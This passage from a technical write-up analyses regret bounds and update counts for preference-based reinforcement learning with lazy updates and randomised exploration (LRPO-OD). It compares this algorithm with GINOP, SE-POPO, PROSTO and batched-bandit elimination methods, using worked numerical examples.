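The argument for RPO is simpler. RPO compares each round's policy with the previous round's, so almost every policy appears twice in the regret sum, each time with weight one half. The comparison policies therefore add only a single term of at most $BLH$ over the whole run.

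For the exploring policy, recall that $\Delta(\theta)$ is the largest improvement on $\pi'$ that any policy achieves under $\theta$. The regret of $\pi_t$ is $\Delta(\theta^*)-\langle\theta^*,\bar x_t\rangle$. The oracle trained $\pi_t$ for the draw $\tilde\theta_t$, so $\Delta(\tilde\theta_t)\le\langle\tilde\theta_t,\bar x_t\rangle+\varepsilon$, and therefore

$$V^*-V^{\pi_t}\;\le\;\underbrace{\Delta(\theta^*)-\Delta(\tilde\theta_t)}_{\text{shortfall of the draw}}\;+\;\underbrace{\langle\tilde\theta_t-\theta^*,\bar x_t\rangle}_{\text{estimation error}}\;+\;\varepsilon .$$

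Suppose the best policy improves on $\pi'$ by 3. Under the draw, the largest improvement appears to be 2, but the policy that achieves it truly improves on $\pi'$ by 1.5. With an exact oracle, the regret is $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$. This is the sum of a shortfall of $3 - 2 = 1$, because the draw underestimates the largest possible improvement, and an estimation error of $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, because it overestimates the chosen policy's improvement.

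The estimation error is the easier part to bound. The draw is at most $c\beta$ from $\hat\theta$, and $\theta^*$ is at most $\beta$ from $\hat\theta$, so the error is at most $(c+1)\beta\,\|\bar x_t\|_{V^{-1}}$.

### Draws that are not optimistic

An optimistic algorithm has no shortfall to bound because it always searches for a parameter with $\Delta(\tilde\theta_t)\ge\Delta(\theta^*)$. A random draw satisfies this condition with probability at least $p=1/(4\sqrt{e\pi})$, and the proof uses this probability to bound the shortfall in rounds where the draw fails the condition.

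Call the set of parameters within $c\beta$ of $\hat\theta$ the wide ellipsoid. Let $\underline\theta$ be the point in it where $\Delta$ is smallest. Since the actual draw lies in the wide ellipsoid, its shortfall is at most $\Delta(\theta^*)-\Delta(\underline\theta)$. Now imagine a second draw $\theta'$ from the same distribution, and suppose that it is optimistic. Then $\Delta(\theta^*)\le\Delta(\theta')$. If $\bar x'$ is the feature difference between the policy trained for $\theta'$ and the comparison policy,

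$$\Delta(\theta')-\Delta(\underline\theta)\;\le\;\langle\theta'-\underline\theta,\bar x'\rangle+\varepsilon\;\le\;2c\beta\,\|\bar x'\|_{V^{-1}}+\varepsilon .$$

The first inequality holds because the policy trained for $\theta'$ is also available under $\underline\theta$, so its value there is at most the maximum. The second holds because any two points in the wide ellipsoid are at most $2c\beta$ apart.

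This bounds the shortfall by an average over optimistic draws only. Since the norm is never negative, its average over optimistic draws is at most $1/p$ times its average over all draws. Hence

$$\Delta(\theta^*)-\Delta(\tilde\theta_t)\;\le\;\frac{2c\beta}{p}\,\mathbb E\big[\|\bar x_t\|_{V^{-1}}\big]+\varepsilon ,$$

where the average is over the draw in round $t$. Strictly, the imagined draw must also land in the wide ellipsoid and the oracle must succeed on it, which lowers $p$ by at most $2\delta/(5T)$.

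So if a bad draw can cause large regret, comparing $\pi'$ with the policy from an average draw must be informative. The argument requires a fresh draw in every round, because with a frozen draw the average would include policies that the learner never runs during the batch, such as B in the earlier two-policy example.

### Adding up uncertainty under a lagging matrix

What remains is to show that the norms cannot stay large for long. Start with the feature differences $x_t$ of the observed trajectories, and let $V_t$ be the design matrix in use in round $t$, which stays fixed within a batch. Let $X=2LH$ be the greatest possible length of $x_t$, and choose $\lambda\ge X^2$, so that no squared norm exceeds 1. Then

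$$\sum_{t=1}^T x_t^\top V_t^{-1}x_t\;\le\;\frac{2(1+C)}{1-1/e}\;d\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{TX^2}{\lambda d}\Big).$$

The proof of this lagging-matrix lemma bounds the sum over one batch. As shown earlier, replacing the fixed $V$ with the running matrix $W$ reduces each term by at most a factor of $1+C$. We also have $u\le2\log(1+u)$ for any $u$ between 0 and 1. If $u=x_t^\top W^{-1}x_t$, then $\log(1+u)$ is the amount by which adding $x_t$ increases $\log\det W$. The sum over the batch is therefore at most $2(1+C)$ times the increase in $\log\det W$ during that batch.

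If the judges label every pair, $V$ equals $W$ after each update, and the batches' increases in the log-determinant add up to its total growth. This total is at most $d\log(1+TX^2/(\lambda d))$ by the same argument that bounds the number of updates. In the earlier run with one feature, 1,000 rounds and eight updates at $C=1$, the sum on the left is 10.6 and the bound without the label-selection factor is 27.6.

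With label selection, the increases in $\log\det W$ can't simply be added across batches, because $W$ is reset to $V$ after each update and $V$ no longer contains every pair. If the selected labels bring $\det V$ up to $\det W$, both log-determinants rise by the same amount over the batch. Otherwise, the greedy guarantee ensures that $\log\det V$ rises by at least $1-1/e$ times the increase in $\log\det W$. The increase in $\log\det W$ over each batch is therefore at most the increase in $\log\det V$ divided by $1-1/e$, and the increases in $\log\det V$ can be added across batches.

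The preprint applies the greedy guarantee to the whole log-determinant rather than to its increase in each batch. It then adds up the batches as if $W$ had grown continuously, which is wrong whenever a reset lowers the determinant. Using the increase in each batch fixes the error and gives the same factor of $1/(1-1/e)\approx1.58$. The regret bound depends on the square root of the sum, so it grows by at most 26%. A team that labels every pair once whenever greedy selection falls short avoids this increase.

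The lemma also shows why the shape of the selected matrix matters so little to the theorem. Selected labels can leave a frequent kind of comparison more uncertain than full labelling would, as in the ten-pair example. But every round with an uncertain comparison increases the determinant, and the total increase is bounded. A poorly shaped matrix can therefore change when the uncertainty occurs, but not the bound on its sum over the whole run.

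If $\lambda$ is smaller than $X^2$, early comparisons can have squared norms above 1. The preprint bounds the number of such rounds but places their contribution under the square root together with $T$. The leading term therefore grows in proportion to $LH/\sqrt\lambda$, a dependence on trajectory length that the order notation omits. Choosing $\lambda=X^2$ removes this dependence from the sum but increases the radius $\beta$ by up to $2BX$, so longer trajectories weaken the bound under either choice.

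### From observed trajectories to policies

The regret bound contains the norm of $\bar x_t$, the average difference between two policies, whereas the determinant grows with $x_t$, the difference between two particular trajectories. Two very different policies could by chance produce similar trajectories in a round, and the learner would then gain little information from a high-regret comparison.

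Because a norm is convex, $\|\bar x_t\|_{V^{-1}}$ is at most the average of $\|x_t\|_{V^{-1}}$ over the trajectories that the two policies could produce. This bound can be loose. For example, if the two policies are identical but chance makes their trajectories differ, then $\bar x_t=0$ but the average of $\|x_t\|_{V^{-1}}$ is positive.

The next step is to show that these averages cannot add up to much more than the norms actually observed. The tool is Freedman's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random quantities can stray from the sum of their expected values when each expected value may depend on the past. The limit depends on the variances. A quantity between 0 and $b$ has a variance of at most $b$ times its mean, so a small mean implies a small variance. For the norms, $b=X/\sqrt\lambda$, and the inequality gives, with probability at least $1-q$,

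$$\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\big[\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}\big]\;\le\;2\sum_{t=1}^T\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}+8b\log(2/q),$$

where the expectation in each round is conditional on everything before it. The price of observing trajectories instead of policies is thus a factor of 2 and a term that does not grow with $T$.

The proof applies this inequality twice, each time with $q=\delta/10$. For the estimation error, the expectation is over the trajectories only, because the draw has already fixed the exploring policy. For the shortfall, the expectation is over both the draw and the trajectories.

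Finally, the lagging-matrix lemma bounds a sum of squares, but the regret involves the norms themselves. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a sum of $T$ numbers by $\sqrt T$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. Writing $Q$ for the right-hand side of the lemma, with $\lambda\ge X^2$, both sums of expected norms are at most

$$S=2\sqrt{TQ}+8\log(20/\delta).$$

The $\sqrt T$ in the theorem comes from this step. With $d=10$, $T=1{,}000$, $C=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\lambda=X^2$, the first term of $S$ is about 1,080 and the second about 48.

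### Where each power of d comes from

Adding up the parts gives

$$R(T)\;\le\;\Big(\frac{2c}{p}+c+\frac32\Big)\,\beta\,S\;+\;\frac52\,T\varepsilon ,$$

where $\beta$ is the largest radius during the run. The oracle's tolerance enters once in the shortfall, once in the estimation error and with weight one half in the comparison policy's loss. With $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt T$, these errors add up to $2.5\sqrt T$, or about 79 over 1,000 rounds. A much looser tolerance, such as a constant 0.1, would make them add up to $0.25\,T$ and spoil the guarantee. A much tighter one would make training more expensive without improving the order of the bound.

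The leading term is a product of three factors, and each contributes one $\sqrt d$.

| Factor | Order | Reason for the $\sqrt d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Radius $\beta$ of the ellipsoid | $\sqrt{\kappa d\log T}$ | The learner estimates $d$ weights |
| Width $c$ of the random draws | $\sqrt{d\log(dT/\delta)}$ | A Gaussian vector with $d$ components has length of about $\sqrt d$ |
| Sum of uncertainties $S$ | $\sqrt{(1+C)\,dT\log T}$ | The determinant can grow in $d$ directions |

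Bounds for optimistic algorithms also contain the radius and the sum of uncertainties, so the extra $\sqrt d$ in the bound for randomised exploration comes from the width of the draws.

The bound on the width is loose. For $d=10$, $T=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives $c\approx17$, although a Gaussian vector with ten components has a typical length of about 3. A standard sharper bound, $\sqrt d+\sqrt{2\log(5T/\delta)}$, gives about 8. Using it would halve the regret bound in this example and reduce $d^3\log^3(dT/\delta)$ in the theorem to order $d^2\log^2(T/\delta)\,\big(d+\log(T/\delta)\big)$. The algorithm would not change, since $c$ appears only in the proof.

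At $c=17$, the shortfall from non-optimistic draws accounts for about 96% of the coefficient of $\beta S$, because it is divided by $p\approx0.086$. The comparison policy's additional loss accounts for about 0.1%, so retraining $\pi'$ only at updates has almost no effect on the guarantee. Most of the bound comes from a pessimistic treatment of non-optimistic draws, which is weak evidence of how much regret they cause in practice.

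### The update count when labels are selected

As noted earlier, an update with greedily selected labels may add as little as $1-1/e$ of $\log(1+C)$ to $\log\det V$. The number of updates $N$ therefore satisfies

$$N\;\le\;\frac{d\,\log\!\big(1+TX^2/(\lambda d)\big)}{(1-1/e)\,\log(1+C)},\qquad X=2LH .$$

The preprint's lemma on updates instead has $\log\frac{1+C}{1-1/e}$ in the denominator, because of the error about greedy selection described earlier, while the theorem has $\log(1+C)$. Both use $LH$ in place of $2LH$. For $d=10$, $T=1{,}000$, $C=1$ and $\lambda=X^2$, these formulas give quite different limits.

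| Formula | Updates, at most |
|---|---|
| Preprint's lemma | 28 |
| Preprint's theorem | 47 |
| $X=2LH$, selection always reaches the threshold | 66 |
| $X=2LH$, worst case for greedy selection | 105 |

All four are of order $d\log T$, so the theorem's claim about the order still holds. But a team that books annotators for 28 sessions based on the lemma could run out of sessions before the end.

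The exact limit also depends on which test the learner uses. The bound of 105 is for the proof's test, which is against $\det V$. The pseudocode's test is against the value of $\det W$ at the last update, so $\det W$ grows by a factor of more than $1+C$ between updates even if selection falls short, and the limit is always 66.

The drawback is that $W$ can then outgrow $V$ by more than a factor of $1+C$, which weakens the regret bound. In the earlier example with three pairs, full labelling gives a determinant of 4.41 and greedy selection only 4.21. With $C=3$, the pseudocode next updates when $\det W$ exceeds $4\times4.41=17.6$, which is 4.19 times $\det V$ instead of 4. The excess is small here, but the published proof does not account for it. Labelling every pair once in such a case resolves the conflict by ensuring that $\det V$ is at least $\det W$ after every update. Both tests then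 allow at most 66 updates and keep $W$ within a factor of $1+C$ of $V$.

The theorem's upper limit on the number of updates also implies a lower limit on the average batch size, of order $T/(d\log T)$, although the theorem writes it as $O(T/(d\log T))$, which reads as an upper limit. In the example, at most 105 updates in 1,000 rounds mean an average batch of at least 9 rounds. Batches can be much longer if the policies differ in only a few features, so a team has to plan for larger batches of comparisons than the formula suggests.

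## What the bound says for a given dimension and horizon

With ten features and 1,000 rounds, the limit is 66 updates, so the average batch could be as short as about 15 rounds. Lazy updating looks much better over longer runs. The regret bound is less useful for numerical estimates, mainly because of its constants and $\kappa$.

### Update counts and batch sizes

The table below evaluates the earlier limit on the number of updates when judges label every pair,

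$$\frac{d\,\log\!\big(1+TX^2/(\lambda d)\big)}{\log(1+C)}$$

for $\lambda=1$. Since $X=2LH$, a feature bound of $L=1$ gives $X=2$ for one-step problems and $X=200$ for a horizon of 100.

| $d$ | $T$ | $X$ | $C$ | Updates, at most | Rounds per batch, on average at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 | 186 | 5,400 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 9 | 56 | 17,900 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 1 | 318 | 3,100 |
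| 4,096 | 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 27,133 | 3.7 |

Raising $C$ from 1 to 9 cuts the limit on updates by more than two thirds, but the leading term of the regret bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt{10/2}\approx2.2$. Making trajectories 100 times longer adds 132 updates to the limit. With $\lambda=X^2$, as in the regret calculation above, $X$ cancels and the limit is 166 for every horizon. If greedy label selection always falls as far short as its guarantee permits, each limit is 1.58 times larger, so 186 becomes 294.

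Batches grow longer over the run, so the average batch size is a poor guide to any particular batch. With ten features, evenly spread data and $C=1$, each batch increases the total data by about 7%. A batch that starts after round 1,000 lasts about 70 rounds, while one near the end of a million-round run lasts almost 70,000. A team should plan its labelling capacity around the last few batches, each of which could require tens of thousands of labels at once.

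The last row has 4,096 features, the width of the final layer in a typical 8-billion-parameter language model. At this size the limit guarantees almost nothing. If the comparisons covered all 4,096 directions in turn, with the largest possible difference each time, the learner would update after each of the first 4,096 rounds and roughly 19,000 times in all.

For fixed $X$, $\lambda$ and $C$, the guaranteed average batch size depends only on $T/d$, the number of rounds per feature. With $X=2$ and $C=1$, an average of 100 rounds per batch takes about 1,200 rounds per feature, or about five million rounds for 4,096 features. If the comparisons vary in only 20 directions, the limit on the number of batches in 100,000 rounds drops from 27,133 to 285. Before committing to a schedule, a team can check how many directions matter by running a few policies and counting the directions in which their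 feature differences are large.

### Trajectory length inside κ

For the Bradley–Terry curve, the inverse slope at a reward difference $z$ is $2+e^z+e^{-z}$. The total reward of a trajectory lies between $-BLH$ and $BLH$, so two trajectories can differ by up to $z=2BLH$, and

$$\kappa=2+e^{2BLH}+e^{-2BLH},\qquad \sqrt\kappa=e^{BLH}+e^{-BLH}.$$

The regret bound is proportional to $\sqrt\kappa$, so it grows exponentially with trajectory length unless the reward per step shrinks to compensate. If $L=1$ and $B=0.1$, the reward for a single step is at most 0.1.

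| Discount rate $\gamma$ | Horizon $H$ | $BLH$ | $\sqrt\kappa$ | Updates in 1,000,000 rounds, at most ($d=10$, $C=1$, $\lambda=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 3.1 | 252 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 5 | 148 | 298 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 22,000 | 318 |

From the first row to the last, the update limit grows by about a quarter, while $\sqrt\kappa$ grows by a factor of about 7,000. The update count alone therefore understates how much the horizon matters.

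A large $\kappa$ also widens the algorithm's random draws, because the radius $\beta$, which sets their width, contains $\sqrt\kappa$. For example, with ten features, $\delta=0.05$ and a million labelled comparisons spread evenly over all directions, a draw changes the estimated reward difference of a typical pair by about 0.17 when $BLH=1$ and by about 1,300 when $BLH=10$. In the second case, the rewards of two trajectories can differ by at most 20, so a learner that followed the theory exactly would still be choosing policies almost at random.

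The formula for $\kappa$ assumes the worst pair of trajectories that $B$, $L$ and $H$ allow. If a team knows that its judges are never that certain, and their most lopsided preference has probability $p$, the largest inverse slope is $1/(p(1-p))$. This is about 21 for $p=0.95$ and 101 for $p=0.99$, so $\sqrt\kappa$ is about 4.6 and 10. To use the smaller value, the team also has to restrict $\hat\theta$ to weights that satisfy the same limit, because the proof uses the slope at every point between $\hat\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

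### When the regret bound beats the trivial one

No policy can fall short of the best by more than $2BLH$, so any learner's regret is at most $2BLH\,T$. The theorem tells us more about the size of the regret only when its bound is below this trivial one. This happens for large enough $T$, because the theorem's bound grows roughly like $\sqrt T$ and the trivial bound grows like $T$.

With the corrected constants from the proof, ten features, $C=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\lambda=X^2$, the crossing comes after more rounds than any team will run: about 4 trillion for $BLH=1$, about 640 trillion for $BLH=5$, and about $7\times10^{18}$ for $BLH=10$.

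If the order notation is read with a hidden constant of 1 and no logarithms, the bound $\sqrt{(1+C)\kappa d^3T}$ falls below the trivial bound $2BLH\,T$ at about 4,800 rounds for $BLH=1$. Restoring the factor $\log^3(dT/\delta)$ under the root moves the crossing to about 60 million rounds, and restoring the constants moves it to 4 trillion. With 4,096 features and 100,000 rounds, even the version without the logarithms and hidden constant is about 1,800 times the trivial bound.

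Much of the gap comes from the pessimistic treatment of non-optimistic draws. An optimistic learner has no such draws, and the same steps applied to it give a crossing at about 20 million rounds for $BLH=1$, which is still a very long run.

The theorem therefore does not help predict the regret of a real run. It is more useful for comparing two values of $C$, because most of the constants do not affect that comparison.

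### How other bounds depend on d, H and κ

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare their regret bound with three earlier ones. Pacchiano and colleagues give a bound of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$ for problems with finitely many states and actions. Wu and Sun give one of order $d^3\sqrt{\kappa T}$ for linear Markov decision processes. Xiaoyu Chen and colleagues, in *Human-in-the-Loop* (2022), get a bound of order $d\sqrt{HT}$, which has no $\kappa$ because they assume that the preference probability itself is linear in known features.

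A more recent result covers rewards and transitions that are smooth functions of the state and action but not linear in a fixed number of features. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, describe these functions with a kernel, a measure of similarity between state–action pairs. Their algorithm, PROSTO, also explores at random, but draws a random function instead of a parameter vector. The regret bound depends on a number $b>1$, which is larger for smoother functions and smaller when states and actions have more dimensions. In $T$ rounds, the regret is at most of order

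$$\kappa\,\max\!\Big(H^{2.5}\,T^{\,1-\frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}},\;\; H^{3}\,T^{\,1-\frac{b-1}{2(b+1)}}\Big).$$

For $b=2$, the first term grows like $T^{11/12}$. Halving the average regret then takes 4,096 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many under a $\sqrt T$ bound. Pavlovic and colleagues write $K$ for the number of rounds and $T$ for the total number of environment steps, $2KH$, so comparing their results with others requires converting the notation.

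For one-step problems, *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) lists bounds of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$ for linear dueling bandits from Saha (2021), Bengs and colleagues (2022) and Li and colleagues (2024). The bound for the paper's own algorithm, GINOP, puts $\kappa$ in a separate term.

| Algorithm or work | Setting | Regret, order of | Trajectory length, apart from $\kappa$ |
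|---|---|---|---|
| LRPO-OD | Any process with an RL oracle | $d^{3/2}\sqrt{(1+C)\kappa T}$ | At most linear |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Finitely many states and actions | $\kappa d\sqrt T$ | Left out |
| Xiaoyu Chen and colleagues | Linear process, linear preferences | $d\sqrt{HT}$ | $\sqrt H$ |
| Wu and Sun | Linear process | $d^3\sqrt{\kappa T}$ | Left out |
| PROSTO | Smooth (kernel) process | $\kappa$ times a power of $T$ between 1/2 and 1 | $H^{2.5}$ to $H^3$ |
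| Three earlier dueling bandit algorithms | One step | $\kappa d\sqrt T$ | None |
| GINOP | One step | $d\sqrt T+\kappa d^3$ | None |

All entries omit logarithms. "Left out" means that the comparison by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues does not show the trajectory-length factor; trajectory length may still have an effect.

Randomised exploration has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in its bound compared with optimism, but its smaller power of $\kappa$ can outweigh this. Ignoring constants, $d^{3/2}\sqrt\kappa$ is smaller than $\kappa d$ whenever $\kappa$ exceeds $d$. With ten features and $BLH=1$, $\kappa$ is 9.5 and the two are about equal. With $BLH=5$, $\kappa$ is about 22,000 and the bound for LRPO-OD is smaller by a factor of almost 50. The bound for PROSTO has a factor of $\kappa$ rather than $\sqrt\kappa$. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so ten steps are enough to make that factor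 about 22,000.

### Taking κ out of the leading term

GINOP chooses the two actions of a comparison together, playing the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards and an uncertainty bonus $\omega$. This bonus is the largest disagreement about the pair's reward difference among all reward functions that still fit the data. An action paired with itself gets no bonus, so the learner tends to compare different actions while it is uncertain. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that with high probability the regret of each round is at most $\omega$.

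The saving in $\kappa$ comes from the fact that comparing two nearly optimal actions gives an informative label. Their rewards are nearly equal, so the slope of $\sigma$ at the difference is close to its maximum of 1/4. The slope can be small only if the two rewards are far apart, in which case at least one action is much worse than the best and the round has high regret.

The proof weights each $\omega$ by the square root of the slope. The weighted sum is of order $d\sqrt T$ without any $\kappa$. Replacing the true slope by 1/4 causes an error that depends on the regret itself, which leads to an inequality of the form

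$$R\le a+b\sqrt R,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad R\le 2a+b^2,$$

where $a$ is of order $d\sqrt T$ and $b^2$ of order $\kappa d^3$. The first term matches a lower bound of order $d\sqrt T$ by Li and colleagues, so no algorithm can improve its power of $d$ or $T$.

Moving $\kappa$ to a lower-order term improves the bound only in long runs. Apart from constants, $\kappa d^3$ is the larger term until $T$ exceeds $\kappa^2d^4$, which is about $5\times10^{12}$ rounds for ten features and $\kappa=22{,}000$. GINOP's bound, like the one for LRPO-OD, is better than the trivial bound only after a number of rounds proportional to $\kappa$. In simulations with ten features, 30 actions and 2,000 rounds, GINOP nevertheless had lower regret than the three earlier linear algorithms. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute this to the earlier algorithms' use of $\kappa$ in exploration, which would mean that narrower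 exploration helps long before the guarantee becomes useful.

The argument does not carry over directly to trajectories. Comparing the best action with itself in a bandit gives a reward difference of zero, but two runs of the best policy in a Markov decision process can have very different total rewards by chance. The label then provides little information, even though the round has no regret.

GINOP also refits its model in every round, so its theorem does not cover rare updates. The determinant argument suggests how a learner could combine GINOP with rare updates in a generalised linear bandit. The learner would multiply each new comparison's $xx^\top$ by the slope of $\sigma$ at the current estimate and keep this weight fixed. It would update when the determinant of the weighted matrix has grown by a factor of $1+C$ since the last update. Since the slope is at most 1/4, the limit on the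 number of updates still applies, with $X^2/4$ in place of $X^2$.

The weights are reliable once the learner knows the reward difference of a pair to within one unit, because an error of that size changes the slope by at most a factor of $e$. When the learner is less certain about a pair, it has to use the unweighted matrix and its wider ellipsoid. This happens in at most about $\kappa d^2$ rounds, up to logarithms, so the regret from those rounds does not grow with $\sqrt T$. This argument is only a sketch, and extending it to LRPO-OD would also require accounting for chance differences between trajectories.

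### From exponential to polynomial dependence on the reward scale

Even in GINOP's bound, the lower-order term grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential for a different goal, finding a nearly optimal policy from as few samples as possible. The setting is language models that answer prompts, with rewards between $-R/2$ and $R/2$, so the largest reward difference is $R$, which corresponds to $2BLH$ in LRPO-OD.

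They attribute the exponential to the answer that the learner compares others against. Suppose the best answer to a prompt is worth 10, a good one 9, and the original model's answer 0. The best answer beats the original model's 99.995% of the time, and the good one beats it 99.988% of the time. The learner would need an enormous number of labels to detect this difference. If the comparison is instead with another answer worth 9, the best answer wins 73% of the time and the good one 50%, a difference that a few dozen labels can reveal.

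Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore improves the opponent in stages:

1. It fixes a policy, called the sampler, to supply the second answer in every comparison. The first sampler is the original model.
2. It trains a policy to beat this sampler as often as possible. The exploration bonus is the estimated probability of winning, not the estimated reward.
3. It makes the resulting policy the new sampler and starts again.

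Within a stage, the learner's shortfall is measured in win probability, so the bound does not include $\kappa$, which comes from converting probabilities into rewards. The total shortfall over $n$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{dn}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a small term from the penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model.

The conversion from win probabilities to rewards comes at the end. Chen and colleagues prove that if an answer is at most one unit better than the sampler's, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R$ times its shortfall in win probability, a factor that is linear in $R$ instead of exponential.

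The earlier stages only have to produce a sampler that is good enough for this step. In the example, a policy whose win rate is within 0.1 of the best possible beats the original answer about 90% of the time, so its answer is worth at least 2.2. Using that answer as the new sampler and repeating the stage gives at least 4.4, then 6.5, then 8.4. In general, about $R$ stages are enough, and the total number of samples for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best is of order

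$$\frac{d\,R^7\,\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers.

Whether $R^7$ is an improvement depends on $R$. At $R=10$ it is 10 million, while $e^R$, which is about the size of $\kappa$, is only 22,000. Ignoring other factors, $R^7$ is smaller than $e^R$ only above $R\approx21$, where a judge would pick the worse of the two most unequal answers less than once in a billion comparisons. Some earlier sample bounds, including the one by Wang and colleagues, contain $\kappa^2$, and $R^7$ is smaller than that from about $R=7$.

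The theorem also assumes that the preference probability is linear in $d$ known features of the prompt and the two answers. If the reward is linear instead, as in LRPO-OD, the probability is a nonlinear function of the features, and a more general measure of complexity has to replace $d$. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Bakhtiari and colleagues that one such measure, the usual eluder dimension, necessarily grows with $\kappa$ in generalised linear models. The bound could therefore regain the exponential factor through the measure that replaces $d$.

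Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the opponent on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using a simpler method that trains the policy directly on preferences. When both answers came from the current policy, the win rate against the original model rose from 87% after the second iteration to 91% after the third. When one answer came from the original model, the win rate rose from 87% to 89%. This agrees with the theory, but the average rewards printed for the third iteration are higher when one answer came from the original model. Those rewards contradict the paper's text, so two entries may have been swapped.

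In the version of SE-POPO that the theorem covers, the learner refits its policy after every label within a stage, so the number of stages is not the number of policy updates. With $R=10$, the sampler changes about ten times. The comparison policy in LRPO-OD also improves during the run, but the regret bound does not reflect this improvement because the proof uses the worst-case $\kappa$ throughout.

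## How few batches can achieve low regret

With ten features, the determinant rule limits a run of a million rounds to 186 updates, a count of order $d\log T$. For a bandit with a fixed list of actions, a learner can use fewer updates by planning each batch as a whole. It can reach regret of order $\sqrt T$ with about $\log\log T$ batches, or five in a million rounds, regardless of the number of features. The method eliminates bad actions from the list. It works well for a short list of answers but has serious problems when the actions are whole policies.

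### Elimination with one design per batch

Suppose the learner has $K$ candidate answers to one prompt and compares two of them in each round. It keeps a list of the answers that could still be the best, and treats each batch as follows:

1. It computes a D-optimal design over the feature differences of all pairs on the list.
2. It runs the pairs in those proportions for the whole batch.
3. It has the comparisons labelled together and fits $\hat\theta$ to them.
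4. It drops every answer whose estimated reward is below that of another answer by more than $w$, the largest error that the design permits for any pair.

If $w=0.3$, the best answer always stays on the list, because its estimated reward can't be more than 0.3 below another's. An answer that is truly worse than the best by more than 0.6 is removed, because its estimated reward is still more than 0.3 below the best answer's. Every answer in the next batch is therefore at most $2w$ worse than the best. Ignoring $\kappa$ and logarithmic factors, $w$ is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ after $n$ labels.

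Unlike in LRPO-OD, the design here decides which answers people see, so it affects regret directly.

Not adapting within a batch also has a statistical advantage. The labels in a batch do not influence which pairs come next, so the learner only has to control the errors for a fixed list of pairs. When the learner observes rewards directly, the error is of order $\sqrt{d\log K/n}$, compared with $d/\sqrt n$ for a confidence ellipsoid that must hold for adaptive data. With 16 answers and 4,096 features, the error is about 38 times smaller, ignoring constants.

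### Why about log log T batches are enough

In the first batch, the learner knows nothing, so $n_1$ rounds can add regret of order $n_1$. After a batch of $n_k$ labels, the surviving answers fall short by at most about $1/\sqrt{n_k}$, again leaving out $d$, $\kappa$ and logarithms. The next batch then adds at most about $n_{k+1}/\sqrt{n_k}$. To keep every batch at $\sqrt T$, the learner sets

$$n_1=\sqrt T,\qquad n_{k+1}=\sqrt{T\,n_k}.$$

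The exponent of $T$ starts at 1/2, and each batch halves its distance from 1. Hence

$$n_k=T^{\,1-2^{-k}} .$$

This length reaches $T/2$ once $T^{2^{-k}}\le2$, or at $k=\log_2\log_2T$. For a million rounds, this is about 4.3, so the fifth batch completes the run. A doubling schedule would take 20 batches, but its early batches are short enough to keep regret low throughout the run. The five-batch schedule controls only the total regret at the end, and the learner must know $T$ in advance.

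With a smaller number $M$ of batches, the same balancing gives a first batch of length $T^a$ with

$$a=\frac{1}{2-2^{1-M}},$$

and each batch adds regret of order $T^a$. For a million rounds, this works out as follows.

| Batches | Lengths in rounds | Regret per batch, order of | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | $T$ = 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 10,000; 990,000 | $T^{2/3}$ = 10,000 | 10,000 |
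| 3 | 2,700; 139,000; 858,000 | $T^{4/7}$ ≈ 2,700 | 142,000 |
| 4 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000; 537,000 | $T^{8/15}$ ≈ 1,600 | 463,000 |
| 5 | 1,000; 32,000; 178,000; 422,000; 368,000 | $T^{1/2}$ = 1,000 | 632,000 |

The learner does not need labels for the last batch, because no decision follows it. With two batches, it tests the answers for 10,000 rounds and then uses one that survives for the rest of the run. This takes 10,000 labels for regret of order 10,000, and by the query lower bound, no smaller order of labels can achieve that regret. A third batch reduces the regret per batch by a factor of nearly four, but takes 14 times as many labels. A team that needs weeks to organise each labelling session could reasonably stop at two or three batches.

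### Prompts that change from round to round

A learner that faces a new prompt in every round can't use one fixed list of answers. Zhang, Ji and Zhou (2022), in *Almost Optimal Batch-Regret Tradeoff for Batch Linear Contextual Bandits*, solve this problem for observed rewards. Their algorithm uses the prompts of one batch to learn an exploration policy for the next. It tries to keep the largest uncertainty about any answer to a prompt small, on average over prompts. An optimal design has the same goal for a fixed list.

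The learner may choose batch lengths adaptively, but it must set each length when the batch begins. With $\lceil\log_2\log_2T\rceil+1$ batches, or six for a million rounds, regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$ up to logarithms. For a million rounds with ten features and at least ten answers per prompt, the order is about 46,000 with two batches, 10,000 with three, and 3,200 with six. If the learner sees all the prompts in a batch before choosing its policy, the order falls to about 22,000 with two batches and 7,200 with three. This setting suits a language-model team that already has its prompts on file.

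An earlier algorithm by Ruan and colleagues (2021) also needed only about $\log\log T$ batches, but according to Zhang and colleagues, its guarantee holds only when $T$ is at least about $d^{32}$, which is $10^{32}$ rounds for ten features. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee holds for any $T\ge d$.

All of these results require the prompts to come from a fixed distribution. If users start asking about something new early in the last batch, the learner does not adapt to it for hundreds of thousands of rounds. The benefit of the determinant rule's additional updates is that its bound holds for any sequence of prompts.

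### Why fewer batches are not enough

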